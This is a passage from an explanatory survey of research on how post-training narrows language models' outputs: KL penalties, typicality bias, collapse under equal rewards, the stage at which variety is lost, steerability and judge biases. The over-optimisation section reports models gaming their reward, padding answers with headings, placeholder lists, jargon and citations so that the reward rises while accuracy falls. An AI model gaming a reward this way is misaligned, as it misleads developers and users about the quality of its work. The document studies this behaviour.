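Whether this is a loss depends on whether the raters made mistakes or had different tastes. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement may be random error. In those cases, amplification works like a majority vote, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. But if raters are split between two poems because their tastes differ, amplification removes one that many readers wanted.

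Some researchers credit the KL penalty with preventing this narrowing. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every answer a probability above zero if the reference model does, and concludes that the model can't collapse. The proof is correct, but it allows an answer to have a probability of one in a million, and readers are unlikely to see such an answer.

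A developer could raise β, but the penalty does two jobs at once. KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals the cross-entropy between the two models, which measures how unlikely the tuned model's answers are under the reference model, minus the entropy of the tuned model, which measures its variety. A larger β therefore protects variety, but it also holds the model close to the reference model's weaker answers. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL term for narrowing. It seems more accurate to blame the use of one weight for both jobs, since a stronger penalty narrows less. (Their own method gives each job a separate weight.)

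Lowering β doesn't always reduce variety, either. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer has a reward of 0.75 and another has a reward of 1.0, but the reference model gives the first about 6.7 times as often. The first answer is more likely at high β, and lowering β to 0.25/ln 6.7, or about 0.13, makes the two equally likely. Both are common near that value, but at β = 0.02 the second is about 40,000 times as likely as the first.

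*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that some deployed models, when asked to choose evenly among several options, gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the favorite's log-odds exceeded 14, or about 1.2 million to 1. Raising the temperature, a sampling setting that divides the log-odds, evens out the probabilities, but a temperature of 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1. The paper attributes the problem to instruction tuning, which includes more than preference rewards, so the result is consistent with the amplification rule but does not confirm it.

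Ordinary training runs may also stop well short of the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train the small model Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a Skywork reward model. The average reward rose from 10.9 to 14.8. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, but the number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed, and the variety of word sequences rose. This narrowing is much milder than the near-total concentration that the formula predicts at a low β.

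### Typicality bias

Readers who think two stories are equally good may still choose the one that sounds more familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), and argue that it would narrow outputs even if the reward model and the optimisation were perfect. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before, and to think text is truer and better when it is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues measure how typical a text is by log π_ref(y | x), the log-probability that a base model assigns to it.

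The main evidence in *Verbalized Sampling* comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper examines 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, using a base model's probabilities to measure how typical each answer is. An answer that was more typical by one standard deviation had 42–47% higher odds of getting the better helpfulness rating, depending on which of two base models was used. If the answers were otherwise equally good, this means raters favoured typicality. Zhang and colleagues also tested five base models without any preference training on pairs from four preference datasets. The models assigned the higher probability to the preferred answer 52–62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

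Two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in quality. A well-organised answer may be both more helpful and more probable, so raters may prefer typical answers partly because they are better. The test with five base models is weaker, since it didn't match the answers even on correctness. The results are good evidence that raters choose typical text more often, but weaker evidence that they do so for reasons other than quality. In a cleaner test, raters would compare texts with the same content in more and less familiar wording.

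If the bias is real, its effect follows from the solution formula. Suppose the reward is

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x),

where q is the answer's true quality and α is the strength of the bias. Dividing by β and exponentiating gives exp(q/β) · π_ref^(α/β). The solution multiplies this by π_ref, so

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(x, y) / β).

When answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so the tuned model raises their reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β.

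Suppose the reference model writes three equally good bear stories 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the power is 6. Raising the three probabilities to that power gives 0.0156, 0.0007 and 0.00006, and rescaling them to add up to one gives the last row of the table.

| Power | Seal is lonely | Seal is a rival | Seal is a liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
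| 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 6 | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% |

If a teacher asked for 30 stories, about 15 of the reference model's would be about a lonely seal, compared with 28 or 29 of the tuned model's.

A power of 6 is only an illustration. *Verbalized Sampling* reports α as 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for the other, but these values apply to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total over the whole answer. For 200-token answers, 0.57 corresponds to an α of about 0.003 in the formula, which gives a power of only about 1.03 at β = 0.1. Even this small increase above 1 can matter, because the log-probabilities of whole answers vary widely. An answer that is more typical by one standard deviation gains about 0.35 in reward, which multiplies its odds by about 33.

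Collecting more preferences of the same kind wouldn't remove this bias, just as it wouldn't remove the bias toward agreement. But narrowing is not guaranteed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that on some datasets, some models' answers were more varied than the human answers they were meant to match.

### One right answer or many good ones

The concentration that removes two of the bear stories would help on the divisor problem. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer, 24, on half of its attempts, 18 on 30% of them, and 20 on the rest. Raising these shares to the sixth power and rescaling them to sum to 100% increases accuracy from 50% to 95%, although the model has learned no new mathematics.

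The gain depends on the model's most common answer being right. If the correct answer were the one the model gives 20% of the time, its share would fall to 0.4%. The chance of finding it at least once in ten attempts would drop from 89% to about 4%.

Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem on which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. A tuned model may try constructions every time, even if only coordinates work. To test this, they trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO, and separately with their own method, which preserves more variety. They then sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from two mathematics datasets. DPO did best on the easy and medium problems. On the hardest school mathematics problems, their method did 10% better at 128 attempts and needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result.

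A developer who allows many attempts at a hard problem will notice the missing solutions. When a model's stories become less varied, however, even the win rate may not change, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization*.

### Equal rewards in theory and practice

A checker gives all correct answers the same reward, so there are no small gaps among them to amplify. In theory, their odds relative to each other stay as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues emphasize the drawback that initially rare correct answers stay rare relative to the others. Their title makes the problem sound more general than it is, since two correct answers that start out equally likely would stay equally likely at the optimum.

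Training often fails to preserve the odds between equally rewarded outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the required format and 0 for anything else. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favored.

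Lanchantin and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The reward depended only on the format, so every valid person scored the same. The original model already chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time, and DPO reduced variety further. Variety fell more in online training, where the model keeps generating its own training examples, so any loss of variety carries over into the data it learns from next.

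These results differ from the theory partly because the solution formula describes the end point of training, while a real run gets there in small steps. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the steps for a simplified model that has a separate adjustable score for each answer and maximises average reward alone. The log-odds of answer i over answer j change at the rate

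p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j,

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, the reward minus the current average. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but training pushes up the more common one faster. That makes it more common still, and the difference between the two pushes grows.

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A on 40% of attempts and by method B on 20%, and gets it wrong on the other 40%. The average reward is 0.6, so both methods have an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Multiplying each method's probability by its advantage gives a push of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for A and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for B. The table uses the equation to show how these values change as wrong answers disappear.

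| Wrong answers | Method A | Method B | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 2 to 1 |
| 10% | 69% | 21% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 1% | 88% | 11% | 8 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 4% | 23 to 1 |

Accuracy climbs from 60% to 99.9% while method B almost vanishes, although the checker never preferred A.

This collapse is not inevitable when correct answers have equal rewards, although Sinha and colleagues say it is. The odds drift only while some attempts are wrong, because once every attempt is correct, all the advantages are zero. A run that ended with 1% errors would leave method B at 11%. A KL penalty also pulls the odds back toward those of the reference model, although that pull was evidently too weak in the experiment with 1 and 2. In language models, an update that favors one solution also changes the probability of similar ones, because each answer doesn't have a separate score.

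The simplified analysis still describes a real tendency. In a test by Sinha and colleagues on a small grid with four equally rewarded target areas, GRPO concentrated on one area, even with a bonus for exploring. Chance adds to the effect in GRPO. A method that the model uses 5% of the time will be missing from about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts, and training can't directly reinforce a solution the model didn't produce.

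### Over-optimisation

Optimising a perfect reward can narrow a model's answers without making them worse. If the reward is imperfect, the answers can also get worse while their measured reward keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

In the classic demonstration, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model, fitted other reward models to its choices, and optimised against those. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold score first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then declined.

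The same pattern appears with rubric rewards, in which a judge model marks an answer against a list of written criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to questions from a separate medical benchmark. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600.

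The two judges' scores moved apart, which suggests that the model had learned what the training judge rewarded. If one judge had been stricter by a fixed amount, the scores would have moved in parallel. The answers also support this interpretation, because late in training they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. But no people graded the answers, so the measured size of the decline depends on how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges them.

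Tasks with an answer key provide firmer evidence. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger test after training, the model missed 141 questions it had previously answered correctly and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. *What Broke & Why* reports a similar failure in a search agent that received partial credit for answers close to the right one. Its reward held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

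During optimisation, answer quality may rise and then fall, improve throughout, or decline from the start. A reward model that scores every answer exactly 5 points too high still ranks them correctly, so selecting the highest-scoring answers can't make the average answer worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses an example of this kind to argue that the outcome depends on whether the reward's errors favour the answers that optimisation selects.

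Neither removing the separate reward model, as DPO does, nor updating it solves the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DPO deteriorates similarly when the model moves far from its reference. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less. The survey also reports that reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tests, but this lead often reverses once a language model trains against them.

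Aouad and colleagues estimate how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model, answer quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the developer has M comparisons, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. The largest possible gain in quality is roughly

s · √(2 · min{K, ln(pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL from the reference model. Beyond K = ln(pM), the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and more optimisation risks fitting the reward model's errors. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit by only ln 10, or 2.3.

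They tested how the results depend on M using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, fitting smaller reward models to between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. They then used each small model to select the best of up to 8,192 answers per prompt. As predicted, the best gold score grew very slowly with the number of comparisons. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M, but with the smallest reward model they barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. The experiment used neither human preferences nor a full reinforcement learning run, so the formula is a better guide to how slowly extra data helps than to exactly when a developer should stop.

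The formula also gives a rough idea of how much variety the model loses for each gain in quality. Suppose the tuned model keeps only the reference model's highest-scoring answers, in their original relative proportions. At a KL of 2, it keeps about one answer in 7 and gains at most two standard deviations. Doubling that maximum gain requires a KL of 8, at which the model keeps only about one answer in 3,000.

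## At which training stage variety is lost

If preference rewards cause most of the loss of variety, a model's answers should stay varied through SFT and become more alike once preference tuning starts. A developer can check this by sampling answers from the checkpoints saved after each stage of one training run.

On story prompts, for example, the variety score of Olmo 3 Instruct fell from 0.540 in the base model to 0.276 after SFT, 0.225 after DPO and 0.202 after reinforcement learning. SFT removed 49% of the base model's score, DPO another 9% and reinforcement learning 4%, which left 37%. Each percentage reflects everything about a stage, including its data, its training method and the state of the model at the start, so a large loss during DPO wouldn't prove that the DPO method caused it.

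### Three ways of training Olmo 3

These scores come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), a study of 13 checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and used a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The variety score is the average distance between these lists across all 120 pairs of answers.

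The checkpoints belong to three training lines. The Think models went through SFT on reasoning examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct models started from the Think SFT checkpoint and went through another round of SFT, on answers that came from a wider range of sources and had no written reasoning, then DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives each stage's average effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

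| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their variety before preference tuning began, so preference tuning of Olmo itself can't explain that loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the SFT data. A model trained to imitate two teacher models will not learn to be much more varied than they are. Both teachers had already gone through post-training, so Olmo may have inherited a loss of variety that began with them.

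The Instruct models fit this explanation but aren't a controlled test of it. Their SFT began from a checkpoint that had already lost 62% of its variety, and the broader data reduced the loss to 38%. The study includes no model trained on the Instruct data directly from the base model, so it can't show how much variety that data would have preserved.

DPO removed more variety from the Instruct models than from the Think models, partly because the Instruct models had more before DPO. It also removed a larger share of it, about 37% compared with 10% for Think, though the two lines used different preference pairs. These figures are averages, and the effect varied widely between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised the Instruct model's variety by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

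Two other studies also find an early loss. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested the earlier OLMo-2-7B with a different measure, based on how improbable each new answer is under a language model given the previous ones. Variety fell at every step from the base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after SFT, and suggests that some of the convergence may originate before post-training.

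The RL-Zero models retained 93% of their variety, but this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of these models also stayed close to the base model in quality, and a model that has changed little will naturally keep most of its variety. They solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

One RL-Zero model did improve greatly, with its success rate on HumanEval rising from 1.6% to 66.5% after longer training on code. Its answers overall were as varied as the base model's, but the variety score for its correct programs alone fell from 0.123 to 0.071. A separate comparison of the programs' structure showed hardly any loss of variety, so even this case doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning reduces variety when it greatly improves a model.

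Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models' answers are alike because the models write out their reasoning first. Suppressing the reasoning left variety about as low as before on most tasks, so the narrowing seems to be in the models' weights. Variety rose slightly on story prompts and more on summaries, an increase that appears in the study's tables but not in its text. On one set of news articles, the variety score rose from 0.091 to 0.220 without reasoning. But the summaries also got much worse, and the share that a judge model preferred to the reference summaries fell from 98% to 50%.

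### Better stories, but fewer kinds

For story prompts, the study also estimates the effective number of distinct outputs among the 16. This number is 1 if all the stories are identical and 16 if they are all unrelated. Suppose eight bear stories share one plot, four share another and four share a third, and the plots have nothing in common. The effective number is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each plot's share of the stories. The result is 2.8, slightly below 3 because one plot is more common than the others.

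The effective number fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in both the Think and Instruct models. Yet the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, chose the tuned models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models lost no variety on these prompts, but their stories were chosen over the base model's only about half the time.

Most of the improvement came during SFT, as did most of the loss of variety. After SFT alone, the Think model already won 96.8% of comparisons and the Instruct model 93.1%. These rates had little room to rise, so they can't show whether the later loss of variety brought any further improvement. A direct comparison between the SFT and final checkpoints would be more informative.

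The loss would also be easy to miss, because the wording became more varied after tuning even though the stories were more alike. A measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think.

### Story endings compared with human ones

A base model's variety isn't necessarily a good standard, because some of it may be incoherence. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used human writing as the standard instead. They cut about 3,350 human stories short at four points and had four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo write five endings for each. Most of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, 230 came from guided writing workshops, and 100 came from StoryStar, a self-publishing site.

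To study theme, Li and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between each sentence and the next, then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. The result is high for an ending that stays on the seal for several sentences and then jumps to the bear's childhood, and low for one that moves by the same amount with every sentence. For emotion, they used a classifier to label each sentence. For style, they measured how much endings to different stories varied, relative to the variation among the human endings. The table shows the results for the *New Yorker* stories.

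| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity | 41% | 79% | 37% | 22% | 21% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Variation in style (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The base model's endings were far more emotional than the human ones and varied much more in style. SFT brought both measures close to the human level, and DPO lowered them well below it. SFT therefore causes the largest drop in style variation relative to the base model, but variation falls most clearly below the human level after DPO. However, it is uncertain how close to the human level SFT leaves style variation. When Li and colleagues compared equal numbers of sentences, it was already down to 0.44 after SFT, and it fell to 0.27 after DPO.

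Emotions also changed selectively. Sentences expressing sadness or fear were slightly more common in the final model's endings than in the human ones.

The first step in the table has a confound because the prompt changed along with the model. The base model saw only the unfinished story, while the tuned models also received an instruction, in chat format, to continue it in the same style and voice. Li and colleagues therefore gave the base model a similar instruction in plain text and recalculated all the values on matched stories. The instruction alone cut the base model's style variation on *New Yorker* stories from 3.02 to 0.70. The SFT model scored 0.52, so the prompt could account for about 93% of the apparent loss at that step.

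The prompt made little difference to style on the other two collections, and it didn't make themes more even on any collection. But the test left out the chat format, which may have its own effect.

All the tuned checkpoints used the same prompt format, so comparisons among them are cleaner. Li and colleagues also measured how much the five endings to a single opening differed in style. This variation was 83% of the base model's after SFT, 37% after DPO and 43% after RLVR, so most of the loss came at DPO. When the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 responded to story prompts, by contrast, most of the loss in variety of meaning came at SFT. Both results can be right, since the studies measured different kinds of variety and also used different model sizes, tasks and sampling temperatures. Even within one model family, the stage at which most variety is lost depends on what the researcher measures.

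The tuned models also wrote similar endings to very different kinds of story. The share of sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity differed between collections by as much as 17.8 percentage points in the human endings, but by at most 3.3 points in the final model's. The instruction told the model to keep each story's style and voice, so it seems to have had trouble varying its writing even when asked.

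### Asking for a different view

A narrow default matters less if users can easily override it, so a loss of steerability may be more serious than a loss of variety. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training a model toward one value makes it worse at adopting the opposite one. They used about 3,000 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing values. For example, a traveller can either schedule a holiday closely or decide along the way.

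The questions cover six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side, which gave 12 runs. They held back about half the questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

They then tested each copy with three kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt showed which answer it chose by default. A steering prompt described one of the values and told the model to answer accordingly. With a recognition prompt, the model had to identify which answer expressed a given value. A question counted as a success for steering or recognition only if the model answered correctly for both values. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 with SFT.

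| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained value by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both values when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both values | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Steerability had fallen to 27% after 48 updates, less than 4% of the run. The declines were just as large on work and family questions, which the training did not include.

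The 11% for recognition is below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the model was probably choosing its trained answer whatever the prompt asked, rather than having forgotten what the other value means. Its free-text answers support this reading. When told to argue for the opposite value, the model still leaned toward it, although its average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement. One-sided training nearly eliminated steerability in multiple-choice answers but reduced it much less in free text.

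The last column shows the effect of a second round of SFT, which trained the model only to match answers to values, for both sides. This restored steerability and mostly preserved the trained default. Dierking and colleagues point out that the recognition and steering prompts are worded similarly, so some of the recovery may be transfer between two closely related tasks. The second round also had side effects. In one of the 12 runs, the model afterwards chose the trained value by default only 35% of the time, and in another only 21% of its free-text answers were valid.

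A model can have a strong default and still be steerable. After DPO, GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained value almost every time at every setting of β. Steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 but fell below 25% at β = 0.05, where the KL penalty is much weaker.

The experiments also give some evidence that training amplifies majorities. In one set of RLHF runs, the preference data favored the target value on 75% of the training questions and the opposite value on the rest. With a very weak KL penalty, Llama chose the target value 93% of the time, about as often as when all the data favored it. With a 55–45 split, it did so 70% of the time. These runs don't directly test how training handles disagreement among people, because the preferences varied between questions rather than between people answering the same question.

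Each setting had only one run, and commercial models rarely learn from such one-sided data. The results show that post-training can damage steerability, but not how often it does so in practice.

### Whether narrowing is mostly quality control

Even if all these measurements are accurate, the lost variety may not have been valuable. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) proposes that a tuned model's answers leave out only information that wasn't useful. It also observes that tuned models tend to write longer answers, so one answer may include views that a base model would have spread over several.

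This defence works well for many requests for advice. Someone deciding whether to change careers may get more help from one answer that sets out four options than from a model that recommends one of them at random. But it doesn't apply to the teacher who needs thirty different bear stories, because one story can't include the others.

On tasks with an answer key, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all 16 answers to each prompt, then among the correct ones alone, which let them separate the removal of errors from narrowing among correct answers. If tuning had removed only errors, the correct answers would be as varied as before. The table shows the average scores for the base and final Instruct models. IFEval tests written constraints such as a required format, and MBPP is a set of short programming tasks. The last column divides the fall in variety among correct answers by the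 fall among all answers.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The study's own summary gives similar shares for most tasks: 83% for IFEval, 57–64% for mathematics and under 10% for HumanEval. For MBPP it gives 38%, but the average scores give 62%. These two figures add up to 100%, so the summary may have swapped the two parts.

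The objection is therefore largely right about HumanEval and partly right about mathematics, but it explains little of the narrowing on IFEval. The HumanEval figure is the least certain because the base model solved few problems. The base model's success rate is 1.6% in one of the study's tables and 18% in another. More generally, the score for correct answers includes only problems that a model solved at least twice. For the base model these are probably the easier ones, so the two models' scores don't cover the same problems.

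Losing variety among correct answers can still be worth accepting. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, so its variety was useful. But the Think model reached 93% with only one answer per question.

On other tasks, the model loses variety without becoming more accurate. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the Think model kept only 21% of the base model's variety, and accuracy fell from 10.0% to 8.6%. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell from 28.5% to 19.3%, so training removed correct answers along with wrong ones.

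Stories have no answer key, so the same separation isn't possible. Li and colleagues consider a version of the objection in which post-training acts like a good editor, cutting melodrama and making the style consistent. They reply that the final model is more muted than human writers and moves furthest from *The New Yorker*, the most heavily edited of the three collections. This is a good argument against the comparison with professional editing, but it doesn't show that readers would miss what was lost, because no readers judged the endings.

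For stories, the nearest equivalent to a correct answer is a story that readers rate highly, and someone choosing from a batch cares most about variety among those. Karouzos and colleagues cite research that supports the objection on this point, in which Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models produce more variety among high-quality outputs. For example, a base model might produce seven kinds of story, only one of them readable, while a tuned model produces two or three good kinds.

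Quality control is a less convincing explanation for lost steerability. When someone asks for a flexible travel plan, a flexible plan is a valid answer, and a model that returns a detailed itinerary has given a worse one.

### What small open models can show about frontier ones

All stage-by-stage measurements come from OLMo models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints after each stage and frontier developers generally don't.

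The effect probably goes in the same direction in other model families. Li and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on the three story collections. Sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity became less common in all nine comparisons, and themes varied less in every family. The results for style were less consistent, and stylistic variation increased for Llama on two of the collections. GPT-4.1 mini, the only closed model in the experiments on values, lost steerability much as the open models did.

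The stage at which variety is lost is less likely to carry over to other models. The large loss at SFT in the Think models seems to depend on their two teachers, and a company that trains on broader examples might see less loss at SFT and more during preference tuning. The 93% retained by RL-Zero is also a poor guide to frontier models, whose reinforcement learning is much longer and changes their abilities far more. If a developer trains separate experts and merges them by distillation, there may be no single sequence of checkpoints to compare.

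Outsiders can send a frontier model the same prompt 16 times and measure how alike the answers are. To find out at which training stage the answers became alike, they would need the earlier checkpoints, which only the developer has.

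## Judging answers that cannot be checked

Someone has to judge whether a model's answers are good, although their similarity can be measured without a judge. A developer comparing stories about bears from two checkpoints can ask ordinary users, paid crowdworkers, experts or a judge model to judge them. After release, a public leaderboard may rank the finished model.

| Judge | Cost | Agreement with experts | Known errors |
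|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Free once a site attracts them | Uncertain; only weakly related to factual accuracy | Rarely check facts; favor length and formatting |
| Crowdworkers | Usually less than experts | Close to zero in one large test | May rate something other than what the developer meant |
| Experts | About $10 for scoring nine texts | High in some studies, lower on matters of taste | Slow and scarce |
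| Judge models | About 0.1 to 1.5 cents per comparison | Moderate, and higher for larger models | Favor formatting, length, one position or their own answers |
| Public leaderboards | Free to read | Depends on the voters | The voters' errors, plus selective testing by developers |

### Which people to ask

Ordinary users supply by far the most judgments. On the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena reports more than 82 million votes. Voters seldom check facts, so in July 2026 Arena had search agents verify over two million claims from answers on the site. In ordinary chat, answers averaged five checkable claims, and 87% of claims were true. If errors fell at random, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵ = 0.50). Models that voters preferred were only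 slightly more accurate than others.

Paid raters can work more carefully, but different groups may rate different things. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter judge model to rate 1,600 machine-written news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same summaries on the same qualities. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.43–0.61 with the experts' average ratings, depending on the quality, but only 0.03–0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

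Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they weren't answering at random. But the experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge model did. Differences between the sixteen systems that wrote the summaries explained 18–34% of the variation in expert ratings but only about 1% of the variation in crowd ratings, roughly what chance would produce. Differences between the source articles explained 11–16% of the variation in crowd ratings, so crowdworkers may partly have rated how much they liked the article. Although the crowdworkers agreed with one another, their ratings would have given a developer almost no help in choosing the best system.

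The judge model still agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. One expert's scores had an average correlation of 0.76 with those of the other two, compared with 0.55 for the judge's scores. Part of that gap may exist because the experts saw each other's first scores before giving their final ones.

Correlation also does not measure whether a judge is too strict. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) uses a measure of agreement that falls when one rater consistently scores lower than another. On fluency, agreement with experts was −0.38 for Gemma 3 and −0.19 for Qwen 3.5, partly because both judges gave much lower scores than the experts. A uniformly strict judge can still rank two checkpoints correctly, but it will reject too many answers if the developer keeps only those above a fixed score.

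Experts agree well on some writing tasks. *RAVEL* (2026) describes 36 paid raters, most of them trained in the humanities or social sciences, whose scores for machine-written texts had a correlation of 0.87. At $10 for nine scores, rating both texts in 10,000 comparisons would cost about $22,000. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests using existing expert judging. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official graders marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. A short-story contest could test writing in the same way, though it would give a developer one result long after the training run had ended.

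### What separate scores miss

When a model's stories become more alike, readers can be worse off even though average ratings and win rates can stay the same. These scores can miss the change because the judge never sees two stories by the same model together.

An average rating may not reflect a loss of variety, even when every individual rating is accurate. Suppose there are ten kinds of bear story, and each reader loves one kind, rating it 9, and rates the rest 6. Equal numbers of readers love each kind. One checkpoint writes all ten kinds equally often, and another always writes the same kind. Both average 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.3. But a reader who looks through ten stories from the first checkpoint has a 65% chance of finding one to love, compared with 10% for the second.

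### How formatting, length and order sway judge models

Judge models make it affordable to score thousands of answers, but their choices can depend on features that have little to do with quality. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models on pairs of answers that should have tied. In some pairs, both answers had the same content, but one used headings, lists and bold type while the other was plain prose. In others, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The table shows how often each judge chose the formatted or padded answer minus how often it chose the other, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the judge always chose the formatted or padded answer.

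| Judge model | Formatted over plain | Padded over concise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can help a reader, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the models chose it 73–97% of the time. Two people are too few to give a precise human rate, but the gap is large. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research in which rich formatting and fake references swayed human judges as well as models.

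Newer models have since replaced these judges, so the old scores are a poor guide to the size of the biases in late 2026. The variation between the judges is more useful, because it shows that a length correction tuned for Gemini 2.5 Pro would strengthen Claude Sonnet 4's preference for concise answers.

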